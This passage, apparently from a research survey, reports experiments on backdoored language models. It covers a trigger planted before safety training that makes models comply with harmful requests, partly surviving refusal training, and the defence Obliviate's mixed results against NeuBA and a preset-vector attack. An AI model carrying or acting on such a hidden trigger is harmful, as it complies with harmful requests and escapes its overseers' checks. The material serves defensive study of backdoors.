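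This is weak evidence about the defences, because BadEdit hardly worked on these models even without them. Its attack success rate without a defence was at most 2% in three of six cases, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama classified film reviews no better than chance. The defences were also applied before the attack, whereas a developer with an inherited backdoor has to act afterwards.

Another of the survey's experiments planted a backdoor before safety training. The models were first trained on 440 examples, 20 of which paired a trigger with harmful compliance, and then on 50 refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, before and after the safety training.

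| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 |
| Llama 3B, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 4B, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

Safety training nearly eliminated the backdoor in only one model. The small increases in other models amount to one to four requests, so they may be noise. The base Llama 3B stopped refusing altogether, which is odd after training on refusals. The test counts any answer without a refusal word as compliance, so these answers may have been nonsense. Clean preference training worked much better against harmful compliance in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used far more data.

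The survey also includes Obliviate, a defence against inherited backdoors designed to survive tuning. It strengthens certain neurons and regularises attention during partial tuning. Obliviate was tested on the encoder RoBERTa against two attacks, NeuBA and the preset-vector attack of Shen and colleagues. Each cell gives the ASR in percent after ordinary tuning and after tuning with Obliviate. "Added layers" means the user froze the model and trained small extra layers inside it.

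| Attack and task | Added layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, film reviews | 100 → 4 | 100 → 10 |
| Shen and colleagues, news topics | 100 → 43 | 100 → 100 |
| NeuBA, film reviews | 100 → 14 | 100 → 79 |
| NeuBA, news topics | 100 → 6 | 100 → 41 |

Obliviate weakened the backdoor in seven of the eight cases without knowing the trigger, so a defence can weaken a backdoor that survives ordinary tuning. Accuracy fell by at most 4.3 points. But with LoRA, Obliviate removed most of Shen and colleagues' backdoor on film reviews and none of it on news topics, and a developer who didn't know the trigger could not tell which had happened.
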